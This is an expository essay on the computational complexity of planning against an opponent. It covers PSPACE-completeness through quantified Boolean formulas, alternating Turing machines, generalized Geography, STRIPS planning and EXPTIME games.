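# The computational complexity of planning against an adversary, and how planning affects an agent's speed

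## Planning problems, complexity classes and measures of speed

Adversarial planning is the problem of finding a strategy that reaches a goal whatever moves the opponent makes. Chess players face this problem, as do security teams defending a network against an intruder. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson distinguishes it from the similarly named study of complex systems such as cellular automata. Its findings on adversarial planning are mostly discouraging. Nobody knows a fast general method, and few researchers expect anyone to find one.

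The speed of an agent that plans against an opponent can be judged relative to the size of the task or relative to a system that does not plan. An agent is slow relative to the task if its computation grows disproportionately as the game gets longer. The two comparisons can give different results, since a planner might be far too slow on large games but barely slower than a non-planner on the inputs it actually meets. The comparison with non-planners also matters in practice because, if planning always requires extra computation, a process that selects systems for speed may select against planners.

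A planner is a system that chooses an action by comparing the consequences of several possible actions. A pure predictor, such as a program that estimates a chess player's next move from records of old games, forecasts an observation or an action and does not choose its forecast for the effects the forecast would have. Planning overhead is the computation a planner uses beyond what a pure predictor uses on the same input.

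A plan is a fixed sequence of actions chosen in advance. It is enough when the starting state is known and every action has one predictable result, as Rintanen (2016) explains in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*. An opponent makes the results unpredictable, so the planner needs a strategy (often called a policy), which is a rule that gives an action for every situation that can arise, including every reply by the opponent. The horizon is the number of moves the planner must look ahead.

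### A game with a million lines of play

In an example game, two sides alternate turns and choose from 4 moves each time. Each side plays 5 times, so the horizon is 10 moves, and every finished game is a win for one side. The game tree, which represents every sequence of moves from the starting position, has a branching factor of 4, the number of moves available at each turn. It contains 4^10 = 1,048,576 complete lines of play.

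The side that moves first has only 4^5 = 1,024 possible plans. A strategy is much larger because it specifies a first move, then an answer to each of the opponent's 4 possible replies, each of the 16 possible pairs of replies, each of the 64 sequences of three and each of the 256 sequences of four, which makes 341 choices in all. It wins only if all 1,024 sequences of opponent replies lead to a won game. A laptop can easily run through a million lines of play, but there are 4^341 strategies, roughly 10^205, so nobody could test them one by one even in this toy game.

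The rules of the game fit in a few sentences, although the tree has over a million branches. A succinct description, which defines a problem by its variables and rules, is typically exponentially shorter than a list of the problem's states. In Rintanen's example, a robot arm can stack blocks on a table in any order. Nine blocks allow 4,596,553 arrangements, but the list of possible actions grows only with the cube of the number of blocks.

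### Decision problems, input size and reductions

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the first side has a winning strategy from a given position. This restriction loses little generality, because an agent with a fast method for answering that question could find a good move by applying the method to each of the 4 positions it can move to. Rintanen points out that a correct next action exists exactly when a complete solution exists, so choosing only the next move and thinking again after the opponent's reply does not lower the complexity.

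The size of an input, written n, is the number of symbols in its description. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2^n. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, with n = 100, n³ steps take a thousandth of a second and 2^n steps take about 40 trillion years.

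Because n is the length of the description, the same task can look easy or hard depending on how it is written down. A planner with no opponent and a complete map of the states can find a route to its goal in time proportional to the size of the map. If it is given the succinct description instead, its worst-case time is exponential in the length of that much shorter input. Rintanen compared the two and showed that the actual number of steps is about the same. In general, compact rules do not contain regularities that a planner can exploit to avoid the work.

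Theorists compare problems using polynomial-time reductions, which are quick procedures that turn any instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. For example, one problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries differ. Rintanen translates it into a question about logical formulas. Each country gives one condition, that it is red, green or blue. Each border gives three, that the two neighbours are not both red, not both green and not both blue. A map with 50 countries and 120 borders becomes 50 + 360 = 410 conditions, and some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them exactly when a colouring exists. A fast method for formulas would therefore give a fast method for maps, so if no fast method for maps exists, none exists for formulas either.

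A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. Complete problems are in this sense the hardest in their class, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class.

### Four classes

P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether a road map contains a route shorter than 50 kilometres between two towns.

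NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known method of finding one is significantly faster than trying all the groups. This problem (with the group size as part of the input, not fixed at 300), the colouring problem and tens of thousands of others are NP-complete, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

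PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. One example comes from the children's game Geography, in which players take turns naming a place that begins with the last letter of the previous one. No place can be repeated, and whoever gets stuck loses. The generalized version replaces the rule about letters with an arbitrary list of which places may follow which. Deciding whether the first player can force a win in this version is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

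EXPTIME contains the problems that can be solved in exponential time, meaning at most 2^(n^k) steps for some fixed k. Chess on an n-by-n board, where a game can last exponentially many moves, is EXPTIME-complete. Lecture slides from Boston University (2019) list this result and the one for generalized Geography.

Each class contains the one before it. A program that can solve a problem in polynomial time can also check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, so P lies inside NP. A program with polynomial memory can try every candidate proof in turn, reusing the same memory, so NP lies inside PSPACE. A program limited to f memory cells can pass through at most c^f configurations, for some constant c, before it repeats one and loops forever. The University of Virginia's lecture slides give this bound as a theorem, and it places PSPACE inside EXPTIME.

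### What is proved and what is only believed

Of these four classes, only P and EXPTIME, at the two ends of the chain, have been proved to differ. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns's *On the computational complexity of algorithms* (1965). The proof constructs a problem that can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. The problem is to take the text of a program, of length n, run the program on that text for up to 2^n steps, and give the opposite of its answer. If a polynomial-time program Q solved this problem, we could pad Q's text with blank comments until 2^n exceeded Q's running time. Q would then finish within the limit when run on its own text, so the correct answer would be the opposite of the one Q gives, which is a contradiction.

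An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm. A PSPACE-complete problem has none either if P differs from PSPACE, but nobody has proved that it does. Rintanen accordingly labels EXPTIME-complete problems "provably intractable" and PSPACE-complete ones "presumably intractable". Goldberg (2023), in his Oxford slides *Computational Complexity*, notes that PSPACE has been proved larger than the class of problems solvable with only logarithmic memory, but this does not settle where P falls between the two.

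The presumption that P differs from PSPACE is strong. If P equalled PSPACE, it would also equal NP, which lies between them, so anyone who believes that P differs from NP must also believe that P differs from PSPACE. In William Gasarch's third poll on P and NP, which Hemaspaandra published in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* in 2019, 109 of 124 respondents (88%) answered that the classes differ, as did 99% of those who had worked seriously on the question. A poll is weak evidence for a theorem, and the decades of failure to find a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem are probably better evidence. Fortnow still described P versus NP as open in December 2026. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's Claude produced a machine-checked proof for a related algebraic question, but that result does not resolve P versus NP and, according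 to Anthropic, no human mathematician had checked it.

Researchers believe that P and PSPACE differ, but what they can prove is much weaker. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) shows that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine, a standard model of a computer, can be done in about √(t log t) memory. The best bound fifty years earlier was t/log t. The result implies that some problems solvable in memory proportional to the input size n require almost n² steps. Williams calls this "a little progress" on P versus PSPACE, which is fair, because proving that the classes differ would take a PSPACE problem for which the number of steps required grows faster than every fixed power of n.

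The standard conjectures leave open whether hard problems take exponential time, as is often said, because a running time can fall between polynomial and exponential. For example, 2^√n eventually outgrows every polynomial, yet for n = 100 it is only 1,024 steps. Many theorists used to rely on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT (the formula problem with at most three variables per condition) needs time exponential in the number of variables. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted it, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* attributes a similar claim to Anthropic. UA.News's *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the algorithm OpenAI published counts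 the solutions of such formulas in subexponential time and polynomial memory. OpenAI had checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying proofs, but outside experts, including Williams, had yet to examine it. Even if the proof holds, NP-complete problems could still lack polynomial-time algorithms, and the result would not directly imply anything about games with alternating moves.

### Completeness and the single chess position

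Completeness concerns how the worst case grows over an infinite family of problems. Ordinary chess has finitely many positions, so in principle an enormous table could hold the right move for each, and looking one up would take a constant number of steps. Theorists generalize chess to n-by-n boards so that they can measure how the worst case grows with n. The EXPTIME-completeness of generalized chess doesn't imply that any particular position is hard, since that position may contain a mate in two.

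Large inputs can also be easy. Completeness results limit algorithms with worst-case guarantees, which must hold for every instance or every opponent. They do not rule out a method that does well on the positions people actually encounter. Rintanen gives two reasons why practical planning without an opponent is often feasible: the plans people need are often short, and good rules of thumb exist for finding them. How far this applies to games depends on the game, and cannot be determined from the complexity class alone.

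### Four measures of speed

"Slow" can refer to at least four quantities, and a planner can do well on one and badly on another.

Total work is the number of steps that all processors perform combined, and it largely determines the cost of energy and hardware. A search that tries every possible sequence of moves in the example game examines 1,048,576 endings. One extra turn for each side multiplies the number of endings by 16.

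Elapsed time is the wait between question and answer. With one processor per line of play, the example takes about 20 rounds: 10 to play the moves out and 10 to combine the results back up the tree. The total work is no smaller, and looking ahead one more turn for each side takes sixteen times as many processors. Researchers have also proved that no PSPACE-complete problem can be solved in time polynomial in the logarithm of n on polynomially many processors.

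A measure of computation per decision after training leaves out everything the agent computed beforehand. A stored policy, which is a strategy held in a table or a trained network, gives an action without search. For the example game, a table of 341 entries is enough and each move takes one look-up, but the entries must be computed first. If each side moved 20 times instead of 5, the table would need about 370 billion entries.

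Memory is the storage in use at any one time. A depth-first search follows one line to its end, records the result, then steps back and tries the next move, so it holds at most the current line of 10 moves and a few notes on each level of the tree. The University of Washington's course slides use this search to show that a game is in PSPACE if it lasts polynomially many moves and its positions are easy to write down and judge. Going from 10 moves to 20 roughly doubles the memory needed, while the number of lines rises from about one million to about 1.1 trillion.

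## Why an opponent makes planning PSPACE-complete

In the ten-move example game, the side that moves first chooses only five of the moves. If it chose all ten, it would only need one sequence of moves that ends in a won position. Logicians write "there exists" as ∃, so the question would be whether

∃m1 ∃m2 … ∃m10: the final position is won.

With an opponent, the planner needs a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every reply to that, and so on until the game ends. Writing ∀ for "for all" and r1 to r5 for the opponent's replies, the question becomes whether

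∃m1 ∀r1 ∃m2 ∀r2 … ∃m5 ∀r5: the final position is won.

The row of ∃ symbols collapses into one, because ten choices by the same side amount to choosing a single plan. Anyone who has the plan can check it by playing it out, so finding a plan of polynomial length is in NP. The alternating row doesn't collapse, because the planner can choose m2 after seeing r1. A "yes" answer then depends on a strategy, which is usually exponentially large when written out as a table.

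The University of Washington's *Lecture 29* gives the analogy "NP is to PSPACE as Solitaire is to Chess." Lecture slides from MIT add P to the comparison as the class of short "zero-player" games. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, so you can find out what happens within a short time just by running the game.

The size of the strategy table is evidence that adversarial planning is hard, but not proof, because there might be a way to decide who wins without writing out the table. To prove that adversarial planning is PSPACE-complete, we must show that polynomial memory is enough to solve it and that every problem solvable in polynomial memory reduces to it.

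### Formulas as games

Both proofs use a problem about logical formulas. A Boolean formula combines variables that are either true or false, using "and", "or" and "not". A fully quantified Boolean formula also begins with a ∃ or a ∀ for each variable, which makes the whole formula either true or false. Deciding which it is is called the TQBF problem, for "true quantified Boolean formulas".

Minea (2019), in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*, describes the equivalent game. Two players set the variables in the order of their quantifiers, with the planner setting the ∃ variables and the opponent setting the ∀ variables. The planner wins if the final assignment makes the formula true, so it has a winning strategy exactly when the quantified formula is true. When two ∃ quantifiers are adjacent, the planner moves twice in a row. Adding a dummy variable that appears nowhere else in the formula restores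 the alternation.

Here is a small example:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z).

The game has three moves and eight possible endings.

| x | y | z | Conditions that fail | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | none | planner |
| true | true | false | (not y or z) | opponent |
| true | false | true | (y or not z) | opponent |
| true | false | false | none | planner |
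| false | true | true | none | planner |
| false | true | false | (not y or z) | opponent |
| false | false | true | (x or y), (y or not z) | opponent |
| false | false | false | (x or y) | opponent |

The last two conditions both hold exactly when y and z are equal. The planner therefore wins by setting x to true, waiting for the opponent to choose y, and giving z the same value as y.

Suppose the planner had to choose z before seeing y, so that the quantifiers were ∃x ∃z ∀y. Its choices would then form a plan, and only four plans are possible. If z is true, the opponent sets y to false and the third condition fails. If z is false, the opponent sets y to true and the second condition fails. The value of x makes no difference, so every plan loses, although a strategy wins. Minea gives a shorter example, in which exactly one of x and y must be true. The formula is true if y is chosen after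 x and can depend on it, and false if y is chosen first.

The winning strategy in the three-move game is simply "copy y", but many strategies have no known short description. If the planner and the opponent alternate, setting 30 variables each, and the planner goes first, the planner's table has over a billion entries. If every true formula had a short proof that could be checked in polynomial time, TQBF would be in NP and NP would equal PSPACE. Nobody has ruled this out, but few complexity theorists believe it.

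TQBF emerged from work on recognizing formulas that have no shorter equivalent. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) recounts how Albert Meyer and his student Larry Stockmeyer tried to classify this problem in 1972. A formula is as short as possible if, for every shorter formula, there exists an assignment of true and false on which the two disagree. Stating this takes a ∀ followed by a ∃. Meyer and Stockmeyer then defined a hierarchy of classes by the number of blocks of like quantifiers, in which NP is the level with a single block of ∃. They proved that if P equals NP, every level of the hierarchy also equals P.

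TQBF allows any number of quantifier blocks, and it's unknown whether a proof that P equals NP would make TQBF easy too. Most theorists believe that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different. If so, a single reply by the opponent can make a problem harder, and each further exchange can make it harder still.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

Minea's algorithm for TQBF removes the quantifiers one at a time. It sets the first variable to false and evaluates the rest of the formula, then sets the variable to true and evaluates the rest again, reusing the same memory. The result is true if at least one evaluation gives true for a ∃ variable, or if both do for a ∀ variable. Once every variable has a value, the algorithm evaluates the formula directly.

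This is minimax search, in which the planner picks the best outcome for itself and the opponent picks the worst outcome for the planner. In the example, x = true is a winning first move because after either reply, y = true or y = false, one of the two choices of z wins. After x = false, the opponent can reply y = false, and then both choices of z lose.

At any moment the algorithm needs to store one value for each variable and, for some variables, the result of an evaluation it has already finished. For 100 variables this takes a few hundred bits beyond the formula. The algorithm can still take a very long time, because it may have to visit 2^100 endings.

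The same search works for other games of polynomial length whose positions are easy to describe and evaluate. The University of Washington's conditions also require that a position's description include any history that affects later moves, and that a computer can list the position's successors in polynomial time. Fortnow points out that the rules of checkers on an N-by-N board set no polynomial limit on the number of turns; that game has higher complexity.

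### Turning a computation into a formula

Adversarial planning could satisfy the memory bound and still be easy, because PSPACE contains P. Proving that it is hard requires reducing every problem in PSPACE to TQBF.

Consider a program that uses at most f memory cells, where f is polynomial in the length of the input. A configuration is the program's complete state at one moment, including the contents of the memory, the instruction the program has reached and the positions of the heads that read and write the memory. Each configuration takes a number of bits proportional to f to write down. By the same counting argument that places PSPACE inside EXPTIME, if the program ever answers "yes", it does so within 2^(cf) steps, for some constant c. We can have the program clear its memory before it answers "yes", so that there is only one accepting configuration.

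The program answers "yes" exactly when some chain of at most 2^(cf) steps leads from its starting configuration to the accepting one. The chain can be too long to write out, but the University of Washington's slides describe a short game that determines whether it exists. The planner claims that a chain exists and names its middle configuration. The opponent chooses one of the two halves to challenge, and the planner names the middle configuration of that half. They continue until a single step remains, which anyone can check against the program's instructions.

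In a chain of 1,024 steps, the planner first names the configuration after step 512. If the opponent challenges the second half, the planner names the configuration after step 768. After ten rounds, one step is left to check. A chain of 2^(cf) steps takes only cf rounds.

If the chain exists, the planner wins by always naming the true midpoint. If there is no chain, at least one of the two halves has no chain either, whatever configuration the planner names. The opponent challenges that half, and the planner must defend another false claim about half as many steps. Eventually the false claim is about a single step, and it fails the check.

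The remaining task is to write this game as a formula of reasonable length. Let φ(a, b, t) mean that the program can get from configuration a to configuration b in at most t steps. The obvious definition is

φ(a, b, t) = ∃m: φ(a, m, t/2) and φ(m, b, t/2).

Minea shows why this fails. The right-hand side contains two copies of φ, each of which contains two more at the next level. After cf levels there are 2^(cf) copies, so the formula is exponentially long and no polynomial-time reduction could even write it down. A better definition lets the opponent choose the half:

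φ(a, b, t) = ∃m ∀(p, q) ∈ {(a, m), (m, b)}: φ(p, q, t/2).

Now φ appears only once on the right. Each level adds symbols in proportion to f, and the number of levels is also proportional to f, so the total length grows like f². If f is 1,000 and the constants are 1, the formula has about a million symbols, whereas the obvious definition produces 2^1000 copies.

When this is written as a Boolean formula, a configuration is a string of bits, so "∃m" stands for a block of Boolean variables. In the University of Washington's version, the opponent's choice is a single bit. If the bit is true, p must equal a and q must equal m; otherwise p must equal m and q must equal b. At the last level, a formula without further alternation checks that p and q are equal or that one step leads from p to q. This formula is short because a step changes only the memory near the program's heads, so each part of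 q depends on only a few parts of p.

A computer can write the formula in polynomial time, so the method is a valid reduction and TQBF is PSPACE-complete. Fortnow credits the theorem to Stockmeyer and Meyer, who used techniques from Savitch's theorem on nondeterministic programs with limited memory. The opponent is essential to the proof because one challenge to either half replaces two separate checks, and nobody knows how to make the same saving using only ∃.

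### Turning a formula into a planning problem

Reducing TQBF to planning is much easier. Given a formula with variables v1 to vn, we define a planning problem that lasts n turns. On turn i, the available actions are "set vi to true" and "set vi to false". The planner moves on that turn if vi is quantified by ∃, and the opponent moves if it is quantified by ∀. The planner's goal is for the formula to be true after the last turn.

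The three-variable example becomes a planning problem with six actions and three turns. In general, the problem's description is about as long as the formula, and the planner has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. A fast algorithm for adversarial planning would therefore decide TQBF quickly, and with it every problem in PSPACE. This reduction and the depth-first search together prove that adversarial planning with a polynomial horizon is PSPACE-complete.

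This argument applies to a planner that accepts any set of rules as input. A program that plays only one game never has to solve most of the planning problems that the reduction produces, so its own problem could be easier. Theorists therefore have to prove hardness separately for games with fixed rules.

### Alternating Turing machines

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) defined a model of computation with the quantifiers ∃ and ∀ built in. A standard Turing machine has at most one possible next configuration at each step. A nondeterministic machine may have several, and it accepts its input if at least one of them leads to acceptance, which corresponds to ∃. An alternating Turing machine also has universal configurations, which correspond to ∀ and lead to acceptance only if all their successors do.

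The paper describes the computation as a set of parallel processes. A process with several possible next steps starts a new process for each and waits for their results. It combines the results with "or" at an existential configuration and with "and" at a universal one. The running time depends on the depth of the resulting tree, not on the total number of processes.

Chandra and colleagues proved that the problems an alternating machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. One half of the proof shows that an ordinary machine with memory T can simulate an alternating machine that runs for time T. The simulation searches the tree depth-first, as minimax does, but keeps only the current configuration and a string of digits that records which branch led there. Storing every configuration on the branch could take memory of order T². The simulation can reconstruct any earlier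 configuration by starting again at the top and following the digits.

The other half uses the midpoint game. If a program needs memory S, an alternating machine can find its answer in time of order S², because, up to constant factors, the game has S rounds and writing down the midpoint in each round takes S steps.

No one can build a computer that runs an alternating machine at its nominal speed, because 100 steps with two branches each would require 2^100 processes. The model is still useful for proving theorems about games. Fortnow describes a game in which two players alternately write bits for a polynomial number of turns, and a polynomial-time judge then reads the bits and declares a winner. One player's turns correspond to existential configurations and the other's to universal ones, so deciding whether the first player can force a win is PSPACE-complete.

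Because the judge can be any efficient program, this one game covers a wide range of contests. Players can write their moves in binary, and the judge can apply the contest's rules and declare a loss for any player who makes an illegal move. The same complexity can therefore arise outside board games, wherever two sides with opposed goals take turns for a polynomial number of moves and the outcome is easy to judge. Chandra and colleagues also showed that alternating machines limited to polynomial memory, instead of polynomial time, solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, the class that fits many games with no bound on their length.

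### Hardness in a game with simple rules

Generalized Geography shows how a game that isn't about logic can encode a logical formula. The board has an arrow from each place to every place that may follow it, and a player names a place by moving a marker along an arrow to it. The game is in PSPACE because no place can repeat, so it ends after at most as many moves as there are places. Thomas Schaefer proved that it is also PSPACE-hard. Minea reproduces Michael Sipser's textbook version of the proof, which converts a quantified formula into a board.

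The board begins with a chain of diamonds, one for each variable. Each diamond has a top, a left side, a right side and a bottom. The marker starts at the top of the first diamond, where the planner moves it left to make the variable true or right to make it false. The opponent's only legal move is then to the bottom, and the planner's only legal move after that is to the top of the next diamond, where the opponent chooses a side. Because each diamond takes three moves, the players take turns choosing values, as in the formula game.

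After the last diamond, the marker reaches a place with an arrow to every condition in the formula. The opponent picks a condition, presumably one it believes is false. The planner then picks one term of that condition, such as "y" or "not z". A single arrow leads from each term back to the side of the diamond that would make the term true.

If the term is true, the marker has already been on that side, so the opponent can't move and loses. If the term is false, the marker has not been there, so the opponent moves it there. The only arrow from that side leads to the bottom of the diamond, where the marker has already been, so the planner can't move and loses. The planner can therefore force a win on this board exactly when it can force one in the formula game.

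The three-variable example gives a board with 22 places: twelve in the diamonds, one from which the opponent chooses a condition, three for the conditions and six for their terms. Suppose the planner goes left for x and the opponent goes right for y, making x true and y false. The planner should then go right for z. If the opponent picks (y or not z), the planner answers "not z", whose arrow leads to the right side of the z diamond, where the marker has already been. If the planner had gone left for z, the opponent could pick the same condition and win, because both its terms would be false.

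Some games with an opponent are easy to solve, even when they closely resemble hard ones. If players may follow every connection between places in both directions, a polynomial-time algorithm decides who wins. It pairs up as many connected places as possible. If every largest pairing includes the starting place, the first player wins by always moving to the partner of the current place. Otherwise the second player wins. The winner can choose every move from a pairing, so the algorithm doesn't need to search the game tree.

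Fortnow reports that Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan proved a generalization of Hex PSPACE-complete, and that Schaefer did the same for Kayles. Most such proofs reduce TQBF to the game, either directly or through another problem.

### Taylor's comparison of decision theory and game theory

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the difference between NP and PSPACE reflects a difference between two ways of thinking. In her view, decision theory, in which an agent tries to achieve its aims as well as possible, roughly corresponds to NP, because all the choices serve the same aim and the only quantifier is ∃. Zero-sum game theory, in which whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other, roughly corresponds to PSPACE, because choices with opposite aims alternate.

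According to Taylor, people without an opponent, as in farming or mechanical engineering, can plan over long periods and do whatever seems likely to work. People with an opponent, as in border defence or computer security, can plan only for the period in which the opponent can't interfere, so they have to observe and react quickly. They also have to check that their plans would survive an attack.

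High-reliability engineering falls in between. A design has to work under many conditions, which one could write with a ∀, but no opponent is searching for the condition that would break it. Taylor acknowledges that many real situations fit neither category, such as when the agents' aims only partly conflict, but she suspects that the two modes of thinking may be distinct rather than two ends of a scale.

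One reader questioned the comparison with NP because NP requires a short proof, and showing that an action has the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) seems to mean repeating the whole calculation. Taylor replied that one can instead ask whether any action has an expected utility of at least k. An action that reaches this threshold is the proof, and repeating the question with different values of k narrows down the maximum. If utilities range from 0 to 1,000, ten questions locate it to within one unit. She agreed that this doesn't give a short proof that a given sequence of actions is the best one.

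Her reply assumes that a computer can calculate an action's expected utility in polynomial time. Another reader argued that this is often false, and that many people would call choosing an opening move in Reversi a decision theory problem. Evaluating that move means working out how the rest of the game will go, so the alternating quantifiers reappear in the utility calculation. I think this objection is right about the labels, because NP fits the problems in which it is easy to check how well a plan works, and decision theory includes many others.

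The theorems also give little direct support to the claim about two modes of thinking, since they describe how worst-case difficulty grows, not how people reason. Even without an opponent, finding a plan can be NP-complete. A proposed plan is then easy to check, but every known algorithm for finding one is impractically slow on some large instances. Taylor's advice to test plans against possible attacks is still sensible, because a plan that works against one sequence of replies may fail against another.

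Another objection was that a zero-sum game is in NP if the planner can simulate the opponent perfectly. If the simulation is fast, the planner can calculate each reply from the earlier moves instead of considering every possible reply, so a fixed sequence of moves is enough. In the three-variable example, the plan x = true, z = true beats an opponent that always sets y to true. The reader accepted that perfect simulation is impossible in practice, but thought that reasonable beliefs about the opponent would put most real problems in the same grey area as high-reliability engineering.

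In a related exchange, Taylor said that predicting an opponent with opposite aims is about as hard as solving the whole problem. That is true of a perfect opponent, because it chooses its replies by solving the same game from the other side. A weak opponent with known habits may take little compute to simulate, but a plan that relies on those habits has no worst-case guarantee. For example, the plan x = true, z = true loses if the opponent sets y to false.

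## How the complexity depends on horizon, information and opponent

The proof that adversarial planning is PSPACE-complete assumes that the game ends after polynomially many moves, that the planner sees the whole position, and that the opponent may choose any legal reply. Without these assumptions, the problem can be anything from solvable in polynomial time to undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance. The common statement that adversarial planning is PSPACE-complete "in general" is therefore too broad. The opponent is also only part of the reason that planning can be PSPACE-complete.

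### Planning without an opponent

Classical planning has one agent, a known starting state and actions with predictable results. STRIPS is a notation for such problems that describes a state by a list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it, and postconditions, which the action makes true or false. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

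Finding a plan of polynomial length is only in NP, but in classical planning the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Suppose n switches are all off and the goal is to turn them all on. Action k turns switch k on and all the lower-numbered switches off, and the agent can use it only when switch k is off and all the lower ones are on. Exactly one action is available at each step, so the agent must go through every n-digit binary number in order. Three switches take 7 actions. Fifty switches take 2^50 − 1 actions, or about 36 million years at one action per second, although the 50 actions have only 2,550 preconditions and postconditions in total.

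A program can decide whether such a plan exists without storing it. With n conditions there are 2^n states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2^n actions. Bylander's algorithm tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks the two halves of the plan one after the other, reusing the same memory. Each level of the search halves the length, so there are about n levels, and the algorithm stores one n-bit state at each. For fifty switches this is roughly 2,500 bits.

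In their Basel lecture slides, *Computational Complexity of Planning*, Helmert and Röger (2025) give a short proof of the other half, that classical planning is PSPACE-hard. They take any program with polynomial memory and represent the contents of its memory cells, the position of its head and its internal state as conditions. They create one action for each instruction and each cell where the program might carry it out. The agent's only available action is always the program's next step, and the agent reaches the goal exactly when the program outputs "yes".

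In the midpoint game, the opponent's challenges reduced an exponentially long computation to polynomially many moves. A classical planner with an exponential horizon does not need an opponent, because it can go through the computation step by step.

If the plan has to be short, the problem drops to NP. Bylander showed that plans never need to be long when no action makes a condition false. The set of true conditions can then only grow, so a plan needs at most one action per condition. The problem is still NP-complete, because making one condition true can block an action that requires it to be false.

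Polynomial-time algorithms exist only under severe restrictions. In one such case, each action changes a single condition and can require conditions to be true but not false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is an example, and the agent can always solve it by unstacking everything and building from the table up. The exact complexity class is still unknown for actions with one precondition and one postcondition of any kind. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, describe this problem as NP-hard and investigate whether it is also in NP.

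### What an opponent adds

Demaine, Hendrickson and Lynch (2020), in *Toward a General Complexity Theory of Motion Planning*, compared similar puzzles with and without an opponent. Robots move through passages, and crossing a passage can open, close or reverse others. In some puzzles, the number of crossings is limited, so the game ends after polynomially many moves. The hard puzzles of this kind are NP-complete for one robot and PSPACE-complete for two robots racing to their own goals. In other puzzles, the robots can undo their changes, and play can last for exponentially many moves. The hard ones are PSPACE-complete for one robot and EXPTIME-complete for two.

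The difference is clear in a maze where each passage closes permanently after one crossing. A lone robot can ignore the closures because its shortest route never uses a passage twice, so ordinary route-finding solves the puzzle in polynomial time. With two competing robots, each can use up a passage the other needs, and deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete.

When play can be exponentially long, depth-first search needs more than polynomial memory, because even one line of play is too long to store. Bylander's midpoint method doesn't help, because the opponent's replies affect which midpoint the game reaches. The relevant theorem is that alternating machines with polynomial memory solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME.

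Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, applied this theorem to planning problems in which an action can have several results and the planner sees which one occurred. He simulates an existential configuration of the machine by giving the planner several actions with one result each. He simulates a universal configuration by giving it one action with several results, so that the environment chooses the result as an opponent would. The planner can guarantee reaching the goal exactly when the machine accepts.

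Rintanen's general definition of success is slightly weaker than beating an opponent, because it allows a strategy to repeat an action until it works, provided that the goal always remains reachable. That is reasonable for a faulty door lock that will eventually open, but an opponent could make the action fail every time. His hardness proof also covers strategies without loops, so planning is EXPTIME-hard under either definition.

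Generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete for a similar reason. Its pieces can return to squares they have left, whereas every move in generalized Geography uses up a place.

### Explicit lists of states

If the input lists every position and every legal move, a computer can solve the game in polynomial time by working backwards. It first marks the positions where the planner has already won. It then marks each position where it is the planner's turn and at least one move leads to a marked position, and each position where it is the opponent's turn and every move leads to a marked position. It repeats this step until it can mark no more positions. The planner can force a win from exactly the marked positions, even if the rules allow play to continue forever.

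Each pass except the last marks at least one new position, so a game with N positions needs at most N + 1 passes. The ten-move example game has 1,398,101 positions if every sequence of moves counts as a separate position, and a laptop can easily handle that many.

The same algorithm solves games with succinct descriptions, but it first has to write out the list of states. A game with n true-or-false variables can have 2^n states, so the algorithm takes exponential time, which puts the problem in EXPTIME. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk call the listed input "flat" and the succinct input "propositional" in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*.

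A planning problem can be hard even when its states are listed explicitly, because another part of the input can be succinct. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, even with the states listed, maximizing reward over a fixed number of steps is EXPTIME-hard when actions have random results. The number of steps is part of the input, and twenty digits can specify more than 10^19 steps.

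### Hidden and extra information

An agent that can't observe anything while it acts needs one plan that works from every state it might be in. The set of states it could be in is called its belief state. Ten true-or-false conditions give 1,024 states but 2^1024 belief states, each of which takes 1,024 bits to store. Planning without observation is classical planning with belief states in place of states, so the memory required rises from polynomial to exponential. The problem is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory.

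Rintanen's hardness proof encodes a program with exponentially many memory cells as a short planning problem, which can't include a variable for every cell. The problem includes variables for only one "watched" cell, and the agent doesn't know which cell it is. A hundred variables are enough to specify any one of 2^100 cells. The plan fails if it misrepresents what the program reads from the watched cell. Since the plan must work whichever cell is watched, it has to represent all of them correctly.

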